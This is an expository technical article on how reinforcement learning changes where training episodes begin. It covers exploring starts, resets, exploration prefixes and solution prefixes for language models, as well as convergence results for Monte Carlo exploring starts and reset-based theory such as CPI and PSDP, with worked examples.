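# Changing where training episodes begin: exploring starts, resets and exploration prefixes in reinforcement learning

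## What a starting-state distribution is and how it can be changed

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding some of the results. Training is usually divided into episodes, each of which begins in some situation, or state, and continues until the agent reaches an end point or runs out of time. The starting-state distribution gives the probability that an episode begins in each possible state. Most researchers treat this distribution as given by the problem. For example, a chess program starts from the standard position, a robot arm from its rest pose, and a language model from the text of a question. But an agent learns mostly about the states it visits, and these depend a good deal on where it starts. Some methods therefore change where training episodes begin and keep the rest of the task the same.

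### A grid of twenty-five cells

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) uses a 5×5 grid as an example. Cells are written as (column, row), counting right and down from (0, 0) in the top left corner. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it was. Every training episode starts at (0, 0). Reaching (4, 0), the top right corner, gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −0.04, and an episode that doesn't reach the goal ends after 250 moves.

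This is a Markov decision process, the standard formal model in the field. It has a set of states (the cells), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a starting-state distribution, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, so it doesn't matter how an agent in cell (2, 3) got there.

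A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following π. The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a first and then follows π. Jiang and colleagues set γ = 0.9, so walking straight along the top row gives a return of about 1.35. The best route from the bottom left corner, (0, 4), takes eight moves and gives a return of about 0.75.

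*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition of an optimal policy as one that maximises the value at all states simultaneously. An agent that walks right along the top row but would bump into walls anywhere else is far from optimal by this definition, yet it earns the same return as an optimal agent when it starts at (0, 0).

### What the agent gets to see

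The probability of a particular run through the environment is a product:

p₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Here p₀ is the starting-state distribution and T is the transition function. The environment fixes the transitions, so a trainer can change only the starting-state distribution and the policy. Together these determine the on-policy distribution, which *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) defines as the proportion of time the agent spends in each state as the number of episodes goes to infinity.

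An untrained agent wanders the grid and sees most of it. Once its policy has improved enough that it walks straight to the goal, it visits only the five cells of the top row and no longer sees the other twenty. Occasional random moves change this only slightly. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. At ε = 0.1, it steps downward from any top-row cell with probability 0.025, so it leaves the row in roughly one episode in ten. The chance that it starts an episode with four random downward moves and reaches the bottom left corner is about 4 in 10 million.

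Suppose instead that episodes begin with equal probability in each of the 24 cells other than the goal. Under an optimal policy, 24 episodes, one from each cell, take 100 moves in total, and at least one of those moves starts in each cell. The wider set of starts therefore keeps every cell at 1% or more of the training data, however good the policy becomes.

Jiang and colleagues measured what happens without it. They trained agents from (0, 0) and tested them from (0, 4), using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q-values and moves each entry slightly towards the reward just received plus the best Q-value available in the next state. One group explored ε-greedily, and the other used an upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried in a given state. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, with 100 runs for each of ten exploration settings. Both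 groups soon performed perfectly from the training corner. From the test corner, the UCB agents reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agents did worst and varied most, even at their best setting, which was 90% random actions. Because the experiment varied exploration and kept the starts fixed, it is evidence that visits matter, but only indirect evidence for changing the starts. Visits are also not the only factor, since methods that update a whole trajectory at once beat ε-greedy Q-learning without better exploration, though they did not match UCB.

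How much an agent can do when its visits narrow depends partly on its learning method. On-policy methods, such as Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), learn from actions the current policy has just taken and then discard the data. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, can also learn from other policies' actions, including old transitions kept in a replay buffer, so an off-policy agent can go on studying an old visit to the bottom left corner. An on-policy agent can't reuse that visit, but *Exploring Restart Distributions* (Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues, 2018) points out that it can collect fresh experience near the states it remembers if something puts it back there. More formally, Weltevrede and colleagues note that data from altered starts are still on-policy data, but for a Markov decision process with a different starting-state distribution, so on-policy methods can use new starts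 as well as off-policy methods can.

Changing the starting states can hurt performance when a neural network replaces the table. Updating a network at one state also shifts its estimates at many others, whereas updating one cell of a table leaves the other cells unchanged. The usual training objective weights the error at each state by how often the agent visits it, and new starts change those weights. Tavakoli and colleagues warn that the best policy a given network can represent under the new weights may do poorly from the ordinary start. They recommend using a network with spare capacity and keeping ordinary starts in the mixture. In their experiments, 90% of the steps still come from ordinary starts.

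### New starts as new tasks

So far, only the starting cell has changed, not the task. Often the task also varies between episodes, with a different goal, maze or maths problem. Formally, the environment draws a context at the start of each episode and holds it constant until the end. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of tasks indexed by context. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context may be visible or hidden, and it can control the starting state, the transitions and the rewards.

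Environments that differ only in their initial state can be treated as one process with a distribution over initial states, and *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) describes its environments this way. Weltevrede and colleagues show that the same holds much more widely, provided that the observation contains everything that affects rewards and transitions. The first observation must then already contain the relevant part of the context, because the context doesn't change during the episode. One can therefore treat observations as the states of a single larger process, whose rewards and transitions don't depend separately on the context because each state includes that information. The context then determines only the state in which the episode starts. With a finite set of training contexts, the starting-state distribution of the larger process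 is the average of the distributions that the individual contexts produce.

Suppose the goal in the grid can be in any of the 25 cells, and the agent sees both its own cell and the goal's. A state is then a pair of cells, and there are 25 × 25 = 625 pairs. "Walk to the top right" and "walk to the bottom right", which used to be separate tasks, are now two regions of one large state space, and an episode's starting state determines which region it enters. Putting the agent in cell (3, 3) with the goal at the top right is therefore both a new start and a new context.

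The argument fails if the agent can't see the goal. An agent in cell (4, 2) that sees only its own position should go up if the goal is at the top right and down if it is at the bottom right, but the observation is the same in both cases. Jiang and colleagues note that the value of such a state is impossible to predict exactly, since it depends on which environment the agent is in. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) deals with a setting of this sort, where the agent observes neither the state nor the context directly. It is not especially unusual, though, for the observation to show everything that matters about the context. Weltevrede and colleagues give the example of Four Rooms, a small maze that the agent sees as an image from above. Contexts differ in the doorways, the goal and the agent's first position. The image shows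 the doorways and the goal, and nothing in the rest of the episode depends on where the agent first stood.

The equivalence also limits what new starts can do. An agent that trains with goals in two corners can reach 50 of the 625 pairs by moving around. The other 575 have goals elsewhere, and moving never changes the goal, so those contexts are unreachable.

### Four ways to obtain them

The most direct way to change the starting-state distribution is to draw a state at random. This requires an environment that can be set to any chosen state and a way to tell which states are valid. Both are easy in the grid. For a humanoid robot in a physics simulator, most random combinations of joint angles and velocities are not valid states, and Tavakoli and colleagues note that the valid state space is rarely known in practice. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that the learner is given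 a reset distribution μ over states from which it can begin. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, call this μ-reset access and distinguish it from a generative model, which lets the learner query any state and action it chooses.

Restoring a saved state is less demanding because nobody has to know the valid states in advance; the agent has already been in every state it saves. The environment must be able to save and reload its full internal state, as most simulators can. A screenshot of a game, for example, is usually not enough to resume it. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) uses the term local simulator access for the ability to start an episode from any state the agent has encountered before.

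An agent can also act until it reaches a new state, then treat that state as the start. Explore-Go, the method of Weltevrede and colleagues, does this by beginning each training episode with a pure-exploration phase of random length. This requires only the environment's ordinary reset, so it remains an option when a simulator has no save function or when there is no simulator.

Language models allow a fourth way. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) describes dialogue as a decision process in which the state is what people have said so far and the action is the next word or sentence. If the state is text, a trainer can create any state by writing it. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, give a model a maths problem and the opening part of a correct solution, called a solution prefix, and let the model continue from there. The environment has to do almost nothing, and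 the hard part is getting a good prefix. This works only if the text is the whole state. If a model has been editing files on a computer, part of its state is on the disk, and the text alone can't recreate it.

### Three different aims

People change starting states for at least three reasons, and success at one says little about the others.

Sometimes the agent never finds any reward. This isn't a problem in the 5×5 grid, but in a grid with 1,000 cells a side, random steps from one corner will practically never reach another. Setlur and colleagues have the same difficulty with problems that their base model fails in all 512 attempts. Their learning signal for each attempt is its reward minus the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt scores zero, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Starting closer to success helps because some attempts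 then succeed, giving the model a signal to learn from.

In other cases the agent would find the reward anyway, and the aim is to learn faster from the ordinary start. Tavakoli and colleagues mainly pursue this aim, along with harder exploration problems, so they test only from the environment's own starting states. Mhammedi and colleagues likewise want a policy that runs without the simulator's help after training. An agent that reaches the goal only when it is placed three cells away achieves neither aim.

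Alternatively, the agent may be expected to cope with situations absent from training. Weltevrede and colleagues cite this goal as the difference between their work and that of Tavakoli and colleagues, which otherwise looks fairly similar. Such situations can be new in quite different ways. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports tests on two sets of mazes, one with the training layouts but different starting positions for the agent, and one with layouts the agent has never seen. The relevant measure is the return in the new situations. The gap between training and test returns can mislead because, as Jiang and colleagues observe, a random policy has no gap.

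The ε-greedy agents in the small grid found the reward and learned quickly from (0, 0), but failed from (0, 4). In Four Rooms, by contrast, PPO with Explore-Go scored lower than plain PPO on its training contexts but higher on new ones.

### What a start costs

Researchers usually compare methods by sample efficiency, the performance gained per step of interaction. It is easy to measure this incorrectly when the starting states change.

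The steps an agent takes to reach a starting state count as interaction with the environment. Suppose it walks four moves from (0, 0) down to (0, 4), where training begins, and then takes the best route to the goal, which is eight moves. The episode uses twelve steps but produces eight steps of training data, so reporting only those eight would understate the interaction by a third. Weltevrede and colleagues include the exploration steps in their comparisons, even though the main agent never trains on them. Their PPO version also trains a separate exploring agent, which uses no extra steps but takes extra computation.

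Restoring a state replaces the steps needed to reach it with a single operation, which is conventionally left out of the sample count. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, for example, count each full or partial episode as one sample and do not count the reset that begins it. This is reasonable for a fast simulator but not for a physical robot, where a person or machine has to put the objects back. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier work that trained a second controller to return the robot to its starting states, and that controller's steps should be counted. To test how good the starting states themselves are, one can temporarily leave out the steps needed to reach them. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) does so by resetting the environment directly to the states that each competing method would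 otherwise have had to reach. This is a fair test of the starting states, though not of the complete methods.

The share of training that begins from restored states also depends on whether one counts episodes or steps. In two of the simulated running and walking tasks of Tavakoli and colleagues, an ordinary episode may last 1,000 steps and an episode from a restored state at most 10. Episodes from restored states supply 10% of the steps, but they make up more than 90% of the episodes if the ordinary ones run to their limit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the different ways of counting agree up to a factor of the episode length. Although this factor is harmless in a theorem, it can be a hundred in an experiment.

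For language models, the effort goes into obtaining the prefixes. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one correct solution to cut a prefix from, so a success rate of one in a thousand means about a thousand attempts. Setlur and colleagues include this sampling in their comparison of total computation, and note that an earlier application of resets to language models, which relied on human-labelled data, had not studied the question. Solutions left over from previous training runs need no new sampling, but only people who already have them benefit. Prefixes written by a person or a stronger model also take labour or computation, even if that work isn't counted among the learner's own steps.

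## Exploring starts in Monte Carlo control

The most thorough way to change the starting-state distribution is to give every state a chance of being the start, as the textbook algorithm Monte Carlo exploring starts does. "Monte Carlo" means estimating Q-values by averaging the returns of complete episodes, and "control" means using those estimates to improve the policy. Each episode can begin with any action in any state, because both are chosen at random. The method therefore needs an environment that can start in any state, such as a simulated card game.

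### The algorithm

The agent keeps a table with one estimate, q(s, a), for each pair of a state and an action. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a starting state and a first action at random, giving every pair a non-zero probability.
2. Take that action, then follow the current policy until the episode ends.
3. Average the return with the earlier returns from the same starting pair, and store the result as the new estimate.
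4. Make the policy greedy, so that in each state it chooses the action with the highest estimate.

The greedy policy only takes the actions currently estimated to be best, so all the exploration comes from the state-action pairs where episodes start. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) requires every pair to have at least a fixed positive probability of starting each episode. The paper shows that a non-zero probability is not enough, because it can shrink too quickly. If a pair has probability 1/(k+2)² of starting episode k, counting from zero, there is an even chance that no episode ever starts there.

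### Five episodes by hand

An example problem has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A, "stop" ends the episode with a reward of 1, while "go" leads to B with no reward. In B, "stop" ends the episode with no reward, while "go" ends it with a reward of 2. The best policy chooses "go" in both states, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from A. All estimates start at 0. The initial policy chooses "stop" in both states, and its choice in a state changes only when another action there has a strictly higher estimate.

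Without exploring starts, every episode begins in A. The agent stops and receives 1, so the estimate for stopping becomes 1 while the estimate for going remains 0. It then stops in every later episode and never learns the value of going. The first action must be random as well as the starting state, because an agent placed in B would also stop if it followed its policy.

With exploring starts, the first five episodes might go like this:

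| Episode | Starting pair | Return | New estimate | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, go | 0 | q(A, go) = 0 | stop in A, stop in B |
| 2 | A, stop | 1 | q(A, stop) = 1 | stop in A, stop in B |
| 3 | B, go | 2 | q(B, go) = 2 | stop in A, go in B |
| 4 | A, go | 1.8 | q(A, go) = 0.9 | stop in A, go in B |
| 5 | A, go | 1.8 | q(A, go) = 1.2 | go in A, go in B |

In episode 4 the agent takes the best route and receives 1.8, but its policy in A doesn't change because the average still includes the 0 from episode 1, when the policy stopped in B. One more good return outweighs that 0. The estimates always mix returns from the current policy with returns from older, usually worse policies, and this causes most of the theoretical difficulty.

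### Which estimates change, and by how much

The table uses initial-visit updates, which change only the estimate for the starting pair. First-visit updates change the estimate for every pair in the episode, using the return from the pair's first occurrence onwards. With first-visit updates, episode 4 would also add a return of 2 to the average for going in B. They use more of the data in each episode, but how often they update a pair's estimate depends on the current policy as well as on the starts. Every-visit updates also count repeated visits within an episode and can give biased estimates.

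One can write all these updates as

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η · (G − q(s, a)),

where G is the observed return and η is the learning rate. Sample averaging sets η to 1/n(s, a), where n(s, a) counts the updates to that pair so far. A scalar learning rate is the same for every pair and depends only on the number of episodes, for example 1/(k+1) in episode k. Convergence proofs usually require that the rates add up to infinity, so that an estimate can travel any distance, and that their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies away.

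### An open question for decades

Richard Sutton listed the convergence of this algorithm as an open problem in 1999. He and Andrew Barto call it "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning" in their textbook. Delattre and Fournier (2025) quote this remark in *Markov Decision Processes*.

The algorithm can't settle on a suboptimal policy. If it did, its estimates would approach that policy's true Q-values, some other action would then look better in at least one state, and the greedy step would switch to it. This argument doesn't rule out the policy changing forever.

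*On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Tsitsiklis, 2002) ruled this out for discounted problems in which every state–action pair starts episodes equally often. The proof covers initial-visit updates with a scalar learning rate. It tracks the difference between the current estimates and what they would become after one step of lookahead. Each update mixes the old estimates with the current policy's true values, and if the mixing weight is the same everywhere, this difference shrinks towards zero or below, apart from noise. The algebra fails when the weights differ between states. Tsitsiklis therefore left first-visit updates open, as they reach some states more often than others even when the starts are uniform. *Errata* (Tsitsiklis, 2020) repaired a gap in the original proof, where one step chose a point in time using knowledge of the future.

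Q-learning, which looks only one step ahead, converges however the starts are chosen, as long as every state-action pair keeps receiving updates. The open question concerns methods that learn from whole returns.

Later results relaxed one condition at a time. Liu (2020), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts*, extended the result for uniform starts to undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually terminates. Liu also proved that the estimates still converge with unequal but fixed starting probabilities if the learning rate for each state is divided by that state's probability, or if the agent uses sample averages. In a two-state simulation without such a correction, the estimates converged only when both states were equally likely.

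Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, proved convergence for problems in which an optimal policy never visits a state twice. The 5×5 grid qualifies because a shortest path never returns to a cell. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, showing that the last decisions settle first, then the decisions that lead to them. A task that loops has no last decision from which to start the proof.

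Delattre and Fournier's proof needs no condition on the structure of the problem and covers first-visit updates, but it holds only for discount factors below 1/2. They show that errors shrink by a factor of γ/(1−γ), which is less than 1 only in that range. This restriction is severe because, at a discount factor of 1/2, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value.

### Three states in a loop

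In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) constructed a problem on which exploring starts fail. Three states form a loop. In each state, "move" earns a reward of 1 and leads to the next state, while "stay" earns nothing and keeps the agent in place. The discount factor is 0.9, and the episode ends with probability 0.1 after every action.

The best policy is obviously to move everywhere. Its value v is the same in all three states and satisfies

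v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v,

where one 0.9 is the discount factor and the other is the probability that the episode continues. So v = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. This agrees with the formula that Oliviers and Vinnicombe give for a longer loop, 1/(1 − γτ), where τ is the probability that the episode survives a move. Staying once and then always moving is worth 0.81 × 5.26, or about 4.26.

In the experiment, the starts depend on the current policy. Suppose the policy moves in states 1 and 2 but stays in state 3, which makes state 3 a dead end where the agent earns nothing more. The scheme then starts 40% of episodes with "move" in state 2, 40% with "move" in state 1, and 20% with "stay" in state 1. A move from state 2 earns 1 and leads into the dead end, so the estimate for that move falls towards 1 until staying looks better and the policy stays in both states 2 and 3. From then on, every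 episode starts with "stay" in state 3, which returns 0, so the estimate for that action falls until the policy moves in state 3 again. The dead end has now shifted from state 3 to state 2, and the process repeats from there. After three shifts and six different policies, the dead end is back in state 3.

This scheme supplies 90% of the starts. The other 10% are drawn uniformly from the six state–action pairs, so each pair has a starting probability of at least 1/60 and the exploring-starts condition holds. If noise makes the policy "move everywhere" or "stay everywhere", all the starts become uniform.

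With initial-visit updates and sample averages, 99.6% of runs settled at a point where all six estimates are near 1.615, less than a third of the optimal value. The other 0.4% found the optimal policy. Initial-visit updates also fail in an older example, from a 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, but that example starts most episodes with whichever action currently looks worse, which few people would do when training an agent. The new example is much closer to normal practice because, in every state, at least as many episodes start with the action that looks better as with the alternative.

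### Why the agent leaves the optimal policy

The runs that settle near 1.615 do visit the optimal policy, and often. They don't remain there because of the learning rates.

Suppose all the estimates are near 1.615, with "move" slightly ahead in every state. The policy is then optimal, but every estimate is too low, by about 3.65 for moving and 2.65 for staying. If both were updated equally often at the same learning rate, the estimate for moving would rise faster and the policy would stay optimal.

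Under sample averaging, though, the learning rate is one over the number of past updates. "Move" collected more updates than "stay" while the policy was going round the cycle, so it now has the lower rate. The starts are uniform at this point, so both actions are updated equally often. By the figures above, once the rate for "stay" is more than about 1.4 times the rate for "move" (3.65 divided by 2.65), the estimate for "stay" rises faster on average and catches up. Then the policy stays somewhere, the returns drop, and the estimates fall again. These rises and falls get smaller as the learning rates shrink, and the estimates converge to the boundary at which moving and staying look equally good.

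Every pair keeps receiving updates forever, so coverage isn't the problem. Delattre and Fournier make the same observation about a one-state example in which a more general version of their algorithm fails. The result also doesn't contradict Liu's proof for sample averages. With fixed starting probabilities, the number of times a pair has been updated is a good guide to how often it is updated now. Here the probabilities change with the policy, and the agent reaches the optimal policy with counts accumulated during the cycle.

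### A repair for initial-visit updates

The repair of Oliviers and Vinnicombe replaces the historical count with the current probability. They write the probability of a starting pair as f(s) · g(a|s), where f(s) is the probability of drawing the state and g(a|s) is the probability of then drawing the action. The learning rate is

η(s, a) = α / g(a|s),

where α is an ordinary scalar rate. Suppose the agent draws the better-looking of two actions 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Updates to the second action are 19 times rarer but also 19 times larger, so the expected change per episode has the same scale for both. The g(a|s) cancels and leaves α · f(s).

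Without noise, every estimate in a given state moves the same fraction of the way to its true value under the current policy. An action can then overtake the one with the highest estimate only if its true value is higher, so every change of policy is an improvement. Noise can upset an individual step, but Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that each change of policy has at least some fixed probability of being an improvement, and that an optimal policy has a fixed probability of remaining in place permanently. There are finitely many policies, so the agent eventually reaches an optimal one and keeps it. The same proof shows that no correction is necessary with a scalar rate if the first action is uniformly random within each state.

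The argument depends only on comparisons between actions within one state, so it doesn't matter if some states receive updates far more often than others. Liu's simulation does not conflict with this, because Liu's algorithm stores one value per state. Choosing an action then means comparing the values of different next states, and unequal updates can distort that comparison.

Earlier repairs divided updates by the probability of the whole state-action pair, so the trainer had to know that probability. Oliviers and Vinnicombe point out that for chess this would mean tracking a distribution over about 10⁴⁵ positions, whereas each position has only some tens of legal moves. Dividing by the probability of the action within its state is therefore practical to compute, but the theorem still assumes a table and a minimum starting probability for every pair. With 10⁴⁵ positions that minimum is negligible,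 and the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so guarantees for large state spaces need other assumptions. Dividing by a small probability also makes updates to rare actions large and noisy.

### First-visit updates

The textbook algorithm uses first-visit updates with sample averages, which the theorem doesn't cover. For this case, Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove a result about a noise-free version of the algorithm and simulate the actual algorithm.

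The noise-free version moves each estimate towards its exact value and increases each count by the probability of an update. On the three-state loop, it does not converge to a suboptimal solution. With four states, it can cycle forever, but only if the policy changes in two states at exactly the same moment. With five or more states, the cycle does not require this exact timing, and it becomes more robust as the loop grows.

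Their example has 13 states, a discount factor of 0.9999 and a probability of about 0.512 that a move succeeds instead of ending the episode. Most episodes start with "stay" in a state where the agent's policy would move. The agent then moves on from there, and first-visit updates count those moves too, so "move" still receives about twice as many updates as "stay". The noise-free process cycles through 26 policies, with one or two dead ends each, while its estimates approach 1.971. The optimal value is 2.050, so the shortfall is about 4%, far smaller than in the three-state example.

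With real, noisy episodes, 40,000 simulations ran for a billion steps each. Each started as if "stay" had already received M updates in every state and "move" about twice as many, with M between 3,000 and 12,000. The proportion that escaped was roughly (2200/M)^5.4, which is about 19% at M = 3,000 and 0.01% at M = 12,000. A sample of the trapped runs continued to a trillion steps, as did eight new runs that started at M = 100,000, and none escaped.

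This is strong evidence that first-visit updates can fail, but not a proof, because a trapped run might still escape later. The simulations don't show how often a run from an empty table would fall into the trap, and the authors had to search for starting rules that would produce one. Both counterexamples let the starting distribution depend on the current estimates. Delattre and Fournier analysed first-visit updates with a fixed distribution over starting states, and expect convergence in that setting at larger discount factors too.

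## Resets to a spread of states: what theory guarantees

For state spaces too large for a table, another line of theory assumes a fixed reset distribution μ and bounds the number of episodes the learner needs to find a good policy. The best of these bounds depend on how well μ covers the states that good policies visit and on which policies the learner can represent, but not on the number of states.

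### A chain of twenty states

One example is a chain of 20 states with two actions in each. The correct action leads to the next state, except in state 20, where it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The wrong action ends the episode with no reward. The correct action varies from state to state, and the learner doesn't know it in advance.

A random policy picks the correct action half the time, so from state 1 it succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. All the other episodes return 0, whatever the agent did.

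Now let episodes begin with equal probability in each of the 20 states. From state 20 the agent needs one correct action, from state 19 it needs two, and so on. The chance of a reward is

(1/20) × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2²⁰) = (1/20) × (1 − 1/2²⁰) ≈ 0.05,

or about one episode in 20. Half of these successes start in state 20 and a quarter in state 19, so the agent learns the end of the chain first. Once it acts correctly in state 20, its success rate from state 19 doubles from a quarter to a half, and the improvement can work its way back to state 1.

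*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses a similar chain in which mistakes set the agent back instead of ending the episode. Two of the three actions lead away from the goal. On a chain of length 50, a random agent takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in whichever direction raises its return, would estimate a gradient of zero until then.

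### The performance-difference lemma

The advantage of an action is what the agent gains by taking it once and then going back to its current policy:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s).

Kakade and Langford's performance-difference lemma expresses the gap between any two policies in terms of advantages. For a task with H steps,

V^π′ − V^π = the expected sum of Aπ(s₁, a₁), …, Aπ(s_H, a_H),

where the states and actions come from running the other policy, π′.

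To see why, suppose an agent follows π′ and keeps a forecast of its return, equal to the reward so far plus what π would earn on average from the current state. The forecast begins at Vπ(s₁) and ends at the actual return. Each step changes it by r + Vπ(next state) − Vπ(current state), and the average change is the advantage of the action taken. Adding up the changes gives the lemma.

We can check this on the chain. The random policy succeeds from state i with probability 1/2^(21−i). Taking the correct action first doubles that probability, so the advantage of the correct action is also 1/2^(21−i). An optimal policy visits all 20 states, and the advantages add up to 1 − 1/2²⁰, which equals the difference between the two policies' returns.

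The lemma averages over the states the better policy visits, but the learner gathers data in the states its own policy visits. Half of the possible gain in the chain comes from state 20, which the random policy reaches once in 524,288 episodes, so its data would suggest that there is almost nothing left to gain.

A reset distribution fixes this if it puts enough probability in the right places. Let d\*(s) be the share of its steps that an optimal policy spends in state s. Replacing d\* by μ in the lemma costs at most the largest ratio between them:

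V\* − V^π ≤ H × max over s of [d\*(s)/μ(s)] × (average over μ of the best advantage in each state).

So a policy is close to optimal if its best available advantage is small on average over μ and the ratio isn't large. For the chain, d\* and the uniform μ are both 1/20 in every state, so the ratio is 1, its smallest possible value. The random policy's best available advantage averages about 0.05 over μ, so the bound is about 20 × 1 × 0.05 = 1, which matches the true gap.

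Without resets, μ is the distribution of states that the random policy visits. That policy takes about two steps per episode, and about one in 1,048,576 of its steps is in state 20, so the ratio there is about 52,000. If μ is instead uniform over 2,000 states, of which the optimal policy uses 20, the ratio is 100. Irrelevant starting states therefore waste episodes in proportion to their number. If μ misses a state that the optimal policy needs, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

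### Conservative Policy Iteration

Kakade and Langford built an algorithm on this lemma, Conservative Policy Iteration (CPI). It uses a "greedy policy chooser", which can be any learning method that returns a policy whose average advantage is within ε of the best achievable. The average is over the states that the current policy visits when episodes begin from μ. CPI repeats four steps:

1. Get a candidate policy π′ from the chooser.
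2. Estimate its average advantage. Start an episode from μ, follow the current policy π, and stop at each step with probability 1 − γ. Take a random action there, then continue with π to see what the action was worth.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and return π.
4. Otherwise replace π by a mixture that follows π′ with a small probability α and π with probability 1 − α, and go back to step 1.

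The small α makes the method conservative. The estimate in step 2 describes the states that π visits, and switching completely to π′ could take the agent to states where π′ acts badly. If A is the average advantage of the candidate and R is the largest possible reward, setting α to (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees an improvement of at least A²/8R. With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and A = 0.1, the new policy follows π′ only 0.125% of the time, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

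Because every update gains at least ε²/72R, and the return can't exceed R, CPI stops after at most 72R²/ε² calls to the chooser. Nothing in this limit depends on the number of states or on μ. The quality of the final policy does depend on μ. If the best average advantage that remains is below ε′, the shortfall from the ordinary start is at most

ε′/(1 − γ)² × max over s of [d\*(s)/μ(s)].

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to H in the earlier formula. The other arises because CPI averages over all the states visited after a reset, and the reset states may make up only a fraction 1 − γ of those.

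These limits are polynomial but can still be very large. CPI guarantees ε′ = 2ε. With γ = 0.95, a ratio of 1 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires ε = 0.000125, which allows up to 4.6 billion updates. As *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) explains, resetting to μ keeps the growth in sample counts polynomial in the horizon, but the guarantee is only as good as μ. Earlier methods by Kearns, Mansour and Ng also avoided any dependence on the number of states, but their sample counts grew exponentially with the horizon.

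The theorem's bound also holds for any other starting distribution, with d\* replaced by how often an optimal policy visits each state from those starts. An agent trained with a broad μ therefore has a guarantee from unfamiliar starting states too, but only if μ covers the optimal policy's route from there. Kakade and Langford also warn that an update can improve the return from μ without improving it from the ordinary start. They suggest mixing some ordinary starts into μ, as Tavakoli and colleagues later did in their experiments.

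### Policy Search by Dynamic Programming

Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) applies μ-resets to tasks with a fixed number of steps. It learns the last step first, using a separate reset distribution μ_h for each step h:

1. Draw states from μ_H, take a random action in each and record the reward.
2. From the available policies, choose the one whose actions earned the most on these data.
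3. Go back one step. Draw states from μ_{H−1}, take a random action, then follow the policy already chosen for step H. Choose a policy for step H−1 from the resulting returns.
4. Continue in this way back to step 1.

Each decision in the chain then becomes a comparison between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. Ten episodes from a given state all miss the correct action with probability 1/1,024. So 200 episodes solve the whole chain about 98% of the time, whereas a random policy starting from state 1 would need about a million episodes to reach one reward.

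*Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an annotated list of such results, credits PSDP to Bagnell, Kakade, Ng and Schneider (2003) and labels it "derandomized". PSDP returns a deterministic policy that can change from step to step, whereas CPI returns a random mixture of policies that is the same at every step.

### What the learner must be able to represent

With a large state space, the learner chooses from a policy class Π, for example everything that a particular neural network can express. Three assumptions about Π are common:

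- Policy completeness: for every policy π in Π and every step h, Π also contains a policy that takes the best action in every state at step h, given that π takes over afterwards. In symbols, it chooses the action that maximises Qπ(x, a) in every such state x.
- Realizability: Π contains an optimal policy.
- Agnostic learning: Π need not contain one, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in Π.

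Completeness implies realizability and is much stronger. PSDP needs it because the later steps of its policy are never perfect. The best action now depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so Π must contain good responses to flawed later steps as well as to optimal ones.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the performance-difference lemma to split PSDP's shortfall into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes per step. The other measures how far Π is from being complete, and more data doesn't reduce it. Both are multiplied by a coefficient that describes the coverage of μ.

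That coefficient has three versions. Here, d_h^π(x) is the probability of being in state x at step h when following policy π from an ordinary start, and P(x′|x, a) is the probability of moving from x to x′ after taking action a.

- Policy-class concentrability, C_conc, is the largest value of d_h^π(x)/μ_h(x) over all steps, all states and all policies in Π.
- All-policy concentrability, C_all, is the same maximum over every possible policy, whether or not it is in Π.
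- Pushforward concentrability, C_push, is the largest value of P(x′|x, a)/μ_{h+1}(x′) over all steps, states, actions and next states.

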